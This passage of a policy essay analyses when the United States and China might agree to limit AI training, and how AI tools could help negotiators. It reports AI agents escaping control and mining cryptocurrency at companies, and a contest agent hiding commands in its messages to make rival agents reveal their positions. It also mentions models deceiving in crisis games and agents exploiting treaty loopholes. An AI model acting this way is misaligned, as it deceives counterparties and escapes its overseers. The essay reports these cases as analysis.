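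In Gan's model, an agreement can also last longer when the two sides have more equal prospects in an open race, although an equal ability to cheat quickly hurts the agreement. If the leader would win 50 percent of the control over AI in an open race, the agreement could last until month 18.9. At 60 percent, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement could last only until month 2.9.

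The best time to negotiate may be when the leading side has begun to doubt that it will win but would still have months to respond to a breach. China has been catching up faster in models than in computing power, which fits this description better than if it were closing the gap in both. If China's own chip industry closed the gap in computing power too, the agreement would need much cheaper or faster monitoring.

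Too much danger can also delay an agreement. Under the full risks of Gan's main scenario, racing from the start carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather let a cheat get ahead than resume the race, so its threat to respond is not believable. It becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, when racing would be survivable enough, and by month 10.4 the agreement would again cost too much to monitor. Gan's dates are illustrative, so they are useful for comparing situations but not as deadlines.

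### The situation in late 2026

Attention to the danger has grown. Before September's Washington summit, the Atlantic Council wrote that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) warned that the AI race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

Incidents at AI companies have made loss of control easier to imagine. The escape of OpenAI's agents and the cryptocurrency mining by Alibaba's agent give the United States and China each an example at home, so neither can dismiss the problem as the other's carelessness. But these incidents did little visible harm, and they did not force Trump and Xi to decide under threat of disaster, as Kennedy and Khrushchev had to.

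A worse incident could help or hurt diplomacy, so negotiators should not assume that a crisis will help. An accident that frightened both governments might help, as the Cuban crisis did, while an attack by one country's AI on the other's networks might hurt, as the U-2 flight did. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open research question how warnings about uncontrolled AI differ from warnings about geopolitical instability.

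The pace of AI research adds pressure, but its effect is also mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute measured two rates of growth in the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete. Over ten months, these tasks would become 2.4 times as long at the slower rate and at least four times as long at the faster one. Epoch AI's figures for contributors to OpenAI's Codex suggest that AI is also speeding up its own development. Leaders who believe these figures have more reason to fear the race, but also more reason to think a small lead will decide it.

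Political will is the weakest of Kingdon's three requirements. The September appeals from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave Trump a chance to present limits as something the industry wanted, but he did not take it. Zartman considers it necessary for leaders to feel deadlocked before they negotiate, and a leader who thinks he can win does not feel that way.

China and the US are still extending their contacts. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that they also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. According to BigGo Finance, they agreed in Shenzhen to continue their trade truce after it expires in January. They currently seem able to agree on dialogue and warnings about incidents, but not on limits on training.

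The calendar offers several chances to change that:

| Date | Event | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami | Trump and Xi expect to meet again |
| 3 January 2027 | New US Congress | New legislators to persuade |
| Autumn 2027 | Chinese Communist Party congress, due every five years | Leaders may avoid risky concessions beforehand |
| November 2027 | G20 summit in Britain | Deadline for the Manchester Compact |
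| November 2028 | US presidential election | A treaty could become a campaign issue |
| 20 January 2029 | New American president | May abandon or revive the talks |

If talks on training limits began in January 2027 and took ten months, a text could be ready for the British summit. If work on verification began at the same time and took eighteen months, it would finish in July 2028, in the middle of the presidential campaign. If the work on verification started now, both could be ready before the campaign dominates American politics.

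The AI Futures Project, an American group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, has proposed a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. As Gan describes it, the two countries would pause AI at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Plan A is a recommendation and includes no estimate of how likely the two countries are to follow it. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today but might if they came to see inspections as the only way to avoid a catastrophe.

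### Signs that a window is opening or closing

During the Moscow talks in 1963, American delegates tried to telephone Soviet geophysicists they knew who understood how to detect underground tests, but nobody answered. Carl Kaysen, one of the delegates, recalled this as a sign that a complete test ban was out of the question. Negotiators can learn more about a government's intentions from whom it sends to talks, or keeps away from them, than from its speeches.

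| What to watch | Opening | Closing |
|---|---|---|
| Delegations | Chip and verification experts with authority to negotiate | Only trade officials attend |
| Official accounts | Both governments publish the same promise | One government announces a promise that the other omits |
| Conditions for talks | A leader drops an old demand | A leader adds a new one |
| Incident channel | A government reports its own failure | Silence after an incident becomes public |
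| Data centres | Governments exchange locations or test monitoring equipment together | More chips go to hidden or hardened sites |
| Armed forces | Generals accept a specific text | Generals insist on exempting their own AI projects |
| Dangerous models | Developers keep the weights secure | Somebody releases or steals weights that can automate AI research |

No single sign is reliable. The pause in nuclear testing lasted almost three years and required both sides to give something up, but it still ended without a treaty. Several signs from different parts of a government would be stronger evidence, especially if they required approval from officials who had previously opposed a deal.

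Zartman warns that missing an opportunity can make the next one less likely, because the parties lose faith in negotiation or regain hope of winning. So when several signs appear together, leaders should send negotiators quickly, even if the parties still disagree about details.

### What to prepare beforehand

Negotiators should prepare a limited agreement as well as a comprehensive one. The limited version would contain only terms that inspectors could check immediately, so leaders could sign it if the comprehensive one failed. Lawyers could prepare the domestic legislation at the same time. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is sceptical of ambitious global agreements, but argues that the United States could make better use of a brief opportunity if it already had working rules at home.

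*Treaty-Following AI* points out that even after an AI emergency, governments negotiating in good faith would still face intrusive monitoring, doubts about whether promises to share benefits would last, and AI agents that exploit loopholes. Its solution is to build agents that refuse instructions that would violate a treaty. Whether or not that proves practical, officials can work on all three problems now, when they have more time than they would in a crisis.

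Some preparations have to come early because they get harder later. Barnett recommends that new AI chips work only while they securely report their location, and that small customers rent computing power instead of buying chips, which would keep the chips in large data centres that inspectors can find. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests an early agreement against secrecy, such as a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines. Governments could agree to this without deciding how powerful AI may become.

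Preparation also means winning over the people whose approval a treaty needs. Before the 1963 test ban treaty was ratified, Kennedy lobbied doubtful senators and negotiated with his own generals, whose public opposition could have defeated it. An American president who wanted limits on AI would have to find out early what the armed forces and the largest AI companies would demand in return. If they insisted on continuing the most dangerous research, as Kennedy's generals insisted on continuing underground tests, the agreement might not be worth signing.

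A limited agreement should also include a deadline for negotiating whatever it leaves out. In the preamble to the 1963 treaty, the parties promised further negotiations on a full ban but set no deadline. An AI agreement could set a date for deciding on algorithm research and lower the compute cap automatically if the talks failed. That would keep pressure on the parties to reach a decision, although a government that preferred the lower cap could get it by letting the talks fail.

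## Using AI to model the other side and search for terms

Negotiators have to guess what the other government would accept and compare more combinations of terms than anyone can keep in mind. AI might do part of this work. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that talks often miss the best terms because time is short, there are many parties, or the parties cannot exchange information openly. It wants people to build negotiation and forecasting tools now, because even a few months' head start could matter when AI is advancing so fast.

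Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Governments are further behind. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) reported that the US Defense and State departments were experimenting with their own systems and that Britain was exploring AI to plan negotiation scenarios, but that practical use was still at an early stage.

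### Building a counterpart model

To build a counterpart model, a team would first collect the other government's speeches, official readouts, votes, laws and past agreements. A language model would sort passages from these by term, such as inspections or chip controls, and record who said what and when. It would then estimate what the government would accept on each term and what it would want in return, giving a probability and citing the supporting passages. Analysts would correct these estimates using intelligence and private conversations. After the Shenzhen meeting, for example, the language model could have set Bessent's three versions of the military promise beside the Chinese readout that left it out.

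Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, recalled that negotiators from 193 countries had to deal with 55,000 comments on the organisation's recommendation on AI ethics, according to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026). She thought AI could have helped map each country's position.

Ma, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, tested AI on a similar task with people who negotiate aid workers' access to conflict zones. GPT-4 filled in standard planning templates for two real cases, listing what the parties agreed on, what they disputed and the motives behind their positions. This took seconds, whereas negotiators took a week or more. On one case, its answers scored 0.92 to 0.93 for similarity to those of practitioners, on a scale where identical texts score 1. But the score compares general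 meaning, so a template could still score well if it got one crucial refusal wrong. The thirteen negotiators interviewed for the study welcomed help with long documents but worried about confidentiality, Western bias and overreliance.

That study is fairly close to real diplomacy, but GPT-4 had case files to summarise, whereas a team preparing for a summit has to estimate limits that the other government is hiding. In October 2025, CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* described an attempt to do this for the war in Ukraine. Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini mostly news articles, told it to play the national leaders, and asked each survey question 1,000 times. On several issues, the averaged answers portrayed both sides as more rigid than human experts thought they were. The simulated Russian leader almost ruled out Western help with Ukraine's rearmament, where the experts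 saw room for compromise. The simulated Ukrainian leader refused to trade away frozen Russian assets.

News articles often report opening positions, and a model that relies on the articles will probably mistake some of those positions for reservation points. Repeating a question 1,000 times evens out random variation in the answers but doesn't correct a slant in the articles. But nobody could compare either set of estimates with the leaders' private limits, so the experts may have been too hopeful.

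Language models can also add biases. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight models in one test recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. The models were giving advice rather than predicting what states would do, but an American team that used one to play Beijing might prepare for a milder opponent than it would meet. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), the research behind the test, describes using off-the-shelf models for such work as high risk. Developers have since replaced those models, so a team would have to repeat the test on the model it used.

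The best check on a counterpart model is to record its predictions before an event and score them afterwards. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. A forecaster who says 80 percent, and is right 80 percent of the time, scores 0.16, and lower is better. Past negotiations make a poor test because the model has probably read how they ended. The American and Chinese leaders also make few decisions about AI in a year, so the team would need to include predictions about trade and arms. Even a good tool may soon reach its limit, since nobody knows how predictable world events are, as *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) acknowledges.

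### Simulating the talks

A team can use its model of the other side to rehearse. One AI agent receives the team's own instructions, and another receives the other side's estimated instructions. The two agents negotiate hundreds of times while the team changes one thing at a time, such as how early to offer chips, and counts how many runs end in agreement. Officials can also negotiate with the agent that represents the other side.

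Some evidence suggests that AI agents do better when they think explicitly about the other side. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues had six agents negotiate over a building project with 720 possible deals, only about 7 percent of which had enough support to pass. Each agent knew only its own scores and its own minimum acceptable score. When GPT-4 played every role, telling it to infer the others' preferences raised the share of successful games from 60 to 81 percent, and the share of deals that all six could accept from 15 to 33 percent. Each version ran only about 20 times, so luck may explain part of the difference. GPT-4 did worse in harder games and in games with uncooperative players.

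A much larger test came from a competition in which people from dozens of countries wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. It involved more than 180,000 negotiations, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. An early analysis, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), covers about 120,000 negotiations, all using GPT-4o-mini. Warm agents reached more deals but got less from each, while dominant agents got more when they reached a deal. The overall winner had instructions to analyse both sides' priorities and limits before bargaining. It reached agreement 81 percent of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for the total value it created.

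These results support thorough preparation, but the competition differed greatly from a summit. Every agent had a clear objective, had no legislature to satisfy, and never had to deal with the same rival again after a bad bargain. The competition also did not test whether an agent behaves like the person or government it represents.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, came closer to testing that. They compared six models with students in four crisis exercises, one of them about the United States, China and Taiwan. Each group of students played a government or an organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round from menus of three to six options. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Picking at random from such menus would match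 the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, so the models did roughly as well as chance in the second round.

This result is discouraging for anyone who wants to simulate a long negotiation, but the students were not ministers, and a second group of students might also have chosen differently from the first. The models' explanations stressed stability and cooperation and contained little adversarial reasoning. But Solopova and colleagues also cite an experiment by Payne (2026) in which leading models, playing opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis, used deception. An agent's behaviour evidently depends heavily on the setting. If every rehearsal ends in agreement, that may only reflect the agents' tendency to cooperate. Simulations are therefore more useful for finding moves that the team had not considered than for estimating the chance of a deal.

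### Searching for packages

Negotiators who settle one term at a time can miss a deal that works only as a package. Suppose the United States and China disagree about three terms: the limit on computing power, American chip controls, and whether inspectors live at data centres or monitor them remotely. Analysts score each choice for each side, in invented points:

| Choice | United States | China |
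|---|---|---|
| Freeze computing power at current levels | +10 | −15 |
| Set a common ceiling | −5 | +5 |
| Keep chip controls | 0 | 0 |
| Loosen chip controls | −8 | +20 |
| Remote monitoring | 0 | 0 |
| Resident inspectors | +18 | −10 |

Software then adds up the scores for every package. A total above zero means that a side prefers the package to no deal:

| Package | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
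| Freeze, keep controls, remote | 10 | −15 |
| Freeze, keep controls, resident | 28 | −25 |
| Freeze, loosen controls, remote | 2 | 5 |
| Freeze, loosen controls, resident | 20 | −5 |
| Ceiling, keep controls, remote | −5 | 5 |
| Ceiling, keep controls, resident | 13 | −5 |
| Ceiling, loosen controls, remote | −13 | 25 |
| Ceiling, loosen controls, resident | 5 | 15 |

Only two packages leave both sides better off. Both loosen chip controls, which the United States would refuse as a standalone term. The package with a common ceiling and resident inspectors is better for both sides than the one with a freeze and remote monitoring. It would also remain acceptable with a larger error in the model of the other side. If China valued the chips at 10 instead of 20, it would reject the freeze package but still gain 5 from the ceiling package.

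CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* applies a similar method to the war in Ukraine. Experts rated how well each of 20 possible provisions would satisfy Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe, and how far each party would compromise on it. Users build a draft agreement and see whether it meets each party's minimum, and the software suggests changes. Because each provision can be included or left out, there are just over a million possible agreements.

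A search this large also magnifies errors, because the packages that look best for everyone will tend to be ones whose scores happen to be too high. Another weakness is that simply adding scores ignores how terms affect one another. For example, China would gain less from buying more chips if a low ceiling stopped it from using them. Negotiators should treat the top results as ideas to raise in unofficial talks, where they might learn whether the scores are right.

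A tool can also show how unsure its estimates are. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, asked 32 people to play tenants negotiating with a GPT-4 landlord over one, three, five or seven issues, each with seven options. Their display starts by treating every option as equally acceptable to the landlord. If the landlord proposes the fourth option, the software multiplies that option's probability by up to 0.8, its neighbours' by 0.4 and the others' by 0.1, then rescales all seven probabilities to add up to 1. Leaving aside some further adjustments, the fourth option's probability rises from 14 to 40 percent, and to 64 percent if the landlord proposes it again.

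Without the display, the tenants' results held steady for up to three issues and then fell sharply. With it, they did not fall significantly even at seven issues. The display also brought agreements on seven issues 12.4 points closer to the best achievable outcomes, but it made almost no difference on a single issue. Everyone negotiated without it first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Renting a flat is very different from limiting AI, but negotiators at a summit also face many issues and get tired. The formula gives more weight to consistent offers, so consistent bluffing would lead to wrong results, and this flaw would matter more at a summit than in a rental negotiation.

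### Finding precedents and loopholes

AI can also search old treaties. A team could use it to find how earlier agreements handled short-notice inspections and compare them by the features that made limits easy or hard to keep. In February 2025, CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* described a trial of this kind with 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 articles about Ukraine. The software retrieved relevant passages before the language model answered, which makes invented facts less likely. The model identified security guarantees and monitoring as common features of peace agreements, as earlier research had.

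The deals it drafted were less useful. In the most limited one, Russia would withdraw its forces from Ukraine in return for little beyond a ceasefire. In the most ambitious, Ukraine and Russia would promise to defend each other. The drafts contained the usual clauses of a peace agreement, but they barely reflected what the two governments would accept.

Before signing, a team could have an AI agent play the cheat and search the draft for the easiest breach that inspectors would miss. In the MIRI draft, for example, it should notice that a large training run could be split into smaller ones. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes a similar tool that would look for ways to abuse a set of rules and suggest safer wording. However, *Treaty-Following AI* cites a study in which models could not yet reliably find hidden weaknesses in legal frameworks. An agent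 that could find them would help cheats as well as drafters. Measuring how often a sensor misses a forbidden run would still take physical tests.

### An intermediary that hears both sides' secrets

Two governments with a zone of agreement may never find it, because neither wants to reveal its minimum first. Forethought proposes a neutral AI mediator that hears private information from both sides without passing it on. In the most cautious version, it would report only whether a deal exists:

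1. The governments agree on the question and examine the software and the machine.
2. Each government privately enters the worst terms it would accept and the trade-offs it would make.
3. The system searches for a package that both would prefer to no deal.
4. It answers yes or no.
5. Technicians from both sides destroy its memory.

Two sides can compare secret numbers without AI. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires could find out who was richer without revealing how much money they had. AI would help when each side's position fills hundreds of pages and the terms depend on one another.

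Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something about the other state's minimum. If State A could use the system repeatedly, it could enter a false minimum of 0.50, then 0.75 or 0.25 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Seven answers would locate State B's minimum to within one percentage point, so the governments should get only one attempt, or very few.

They might still lie on that one attempt. Forethought acknowledges that, by mathematical theorems, the parties will sometimes benefit from misleading the mediator. Economists have worked out a simple case in which a painting's seller and buyer each give an intermediary a figure, and the intermediary sets the price halfway between the two. The seller's true minimum and the buyer's true maximum could each be anything from 0 to 100. Each gains by exaggerating a little. In the standard solution, they complete the sale only if the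 buyer's maximum is at least 25 above the seller's minimum, so they miss about 44 percent of the sales that both would want. But people exaggerate in ordinary bargaining too, so an intermediary could still be an improvement.

Security is the larger obstacle. In the MIT competition, the agent that claimed the most value for itself hid commands in its messages that made rival agents reveal their bargaining positions. Forethought concedes that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations does not exist today. Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on whose model to use and whose chips to run it on. After a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, in *AI and the Future of Mediation*, recommended starting with a small trial of scenario simulation and leaving mediators in control.

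A similar system could help with inspections. The parties would choose the questions, and an AI auditor would read the inspected company's records and ask for anything missing. It would report its answers and how good its access had been, and the operators would then delete the data. If both sides trusted the auditor, closer inspection would expose fewer secrets, which would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Forethought considers this technically difficult because the auditor would have to be extremely reliable. The auditor would also see only the records it received, so inspectors would still have to look for undeclared chips.

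### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

AI might also make promises more believable. *Treaty-Following AI* describes how an agent could refuse to breach a treaty. Before acting, it would find the provisions that might apply, consider plausible readings and look up any rulings by the treaty's tribunal. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if that chance was higher than the treaty allowed. For example, if an official told an agent bound by the MIRI draft to start a training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the agent would determine that a run of this size needs advance approval and refuse if it found none.

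Automation leaves fewer people who might report a treaty breach. An AI agent loyal only to its government would be less likely than an employee to refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it, and it has no career or freedom to lose by obeying. Agents that follow the treaty could replace part of the protection those people provided.

Models are already fairly good at legal writing. In a 2025 international moot court competition, judges gave anonymous AI-written submissions average to superior scores, some of them nearly perfect, although the legal analysis was weaker than the organisation. But when the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models to identify rules of customary international law, the models described the correct method but had not used it. Inspectors therefore could not rely on an agent's written reasoning to learn why it had allowed an action.

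Each government would also have to confirm which agents the other was using. Either government could cheat by running an unrestricted copy in another building, so both would still need to let inspectors see what their chips were doing. A tool that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. Forethought warns that governments might race to extort one another, or commit themselves to choices before they understand them.

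### When better information opens or closes a zone

Most of these tools are supposed to give governments better information. The failing case of the two-state model, in which each state thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning the race, shows how much that could change:

| What the states believe or can check | Smallest share A would accept | Smallest share B would accept | Width of the zone |
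|---|---|---|---|
| Failing case | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.30 |
| Chances of winning corrected to 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Same beliefs, with undetected cheating cut from 0.10 to 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Corrected chances, cheating at 0.10, but risk of racing 0.02 instead of 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| Corrected chances, risk of racing 0.02 and cheating at 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

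Correcting the beliefs creates a zone even though nothing else has changed. The beliefs don't have to be exactly right, since a zone exists once the two chances add up to less than 1.10. But B has to do all the adjusting, from insisting on 0.65 of the benefits to getting at most 0.35. B would have good reason to distrust a forecast that reduced its share so much, especially one from an American model. Forethought suggests that trusted AI systems with strong track records could help align the two sides' expectations. B would probably need to see such a system make accurate predictions for some time, including ones that A disliked.

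Reassuring news about the danger has the opposite effect. If the states learn that racing carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 3 percent, the deal no longer reduces the danger enough to justify the inspections and the risk of cheating. No terms are then acceptable to both states, even though neither has misunderstood anything. Better verification would make a deal possible again.

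Whether the states reach a deal can therefore depend on whether they sign before or after they learn the risk. Suppose they think the risk is equally likely to be 2 or 4 percent, and so put it at 3 percent. If they sign before finding out, each expects to gain 5. If they find out first, they sign only when the risk is 4 percent, and each then gains 15. Waiting gives each state an average gain of 7.5, so both would rather wait, even though this halves the chance of a deal. Countries outside the agreement would also suffer in a catastrophe, so they might prefer that the two states sign at once.

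### Why governments may not use the tools, or trust them

Leaders may ignore what the tools produce. At the event Digital Watch covered, Robyn Scott, who runs a company that trains public servants, described a survey of 5,000 of them. More than 90 percent saw great possibilities for AI in government, but only 26 percent said they understood their country's ethical rules for it. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt negotiation tools more slowly than businesses. Even if no leader consults a tool about a deal, it could still influence the deal through officials, who choose most of the options that leaders see.

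Scott also warned that people stop paying attention once a system is usually right. That could be harmful, because IFIT, an organisation that works on peace negotiations, reported in July 2025 that all major language models gave dangerous advice on resolving conflicts. A team can reduce this risk by having analysts write down their own estimates before they see the software's.

One side might also use better tools to exploit the other. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more in simulated retail sales. In another case, an agent agreed to pay $900 for a phone when its user wanted to spend $500. But exploitation can also damage relations between governments that have to keep dealing with each other. In the MIT competition, the agent that extracted its rivals' secrets ranked in the bottom 4 percent for how satisfied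 they were. The United States and China are also close enough in model capability that neither would have a large advantage for long. A smaller country invited to join their agreement might have no comparable tools, and could reasonably ask for independent help before signing.

Deception is harder to counter. A government that knows its rival's software reads every speech can write speeches to mislead it. At the event that Digital Watch covered, Charlie Posniak, a researcher at Harvard's Belfer Center, named deliberate misrepresentation as one of three main technical challenges for AI in diplomacy. More capable models will analyze statements more carefully, but they cannot infer a government's private limit from statements it would make regardless of that limit. Actions that require a sacrifice remain better evidence, but governments take few of them, so the tools will have little of this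 evidence to analyze.

Accurate information also would not remove conflicting interests. In 1955 Dulles thought the United States could get better terms from the Soviet Union by waiting. He would still have waited even if Soviet negotiators had learned this from a perfect AI model of the American side.
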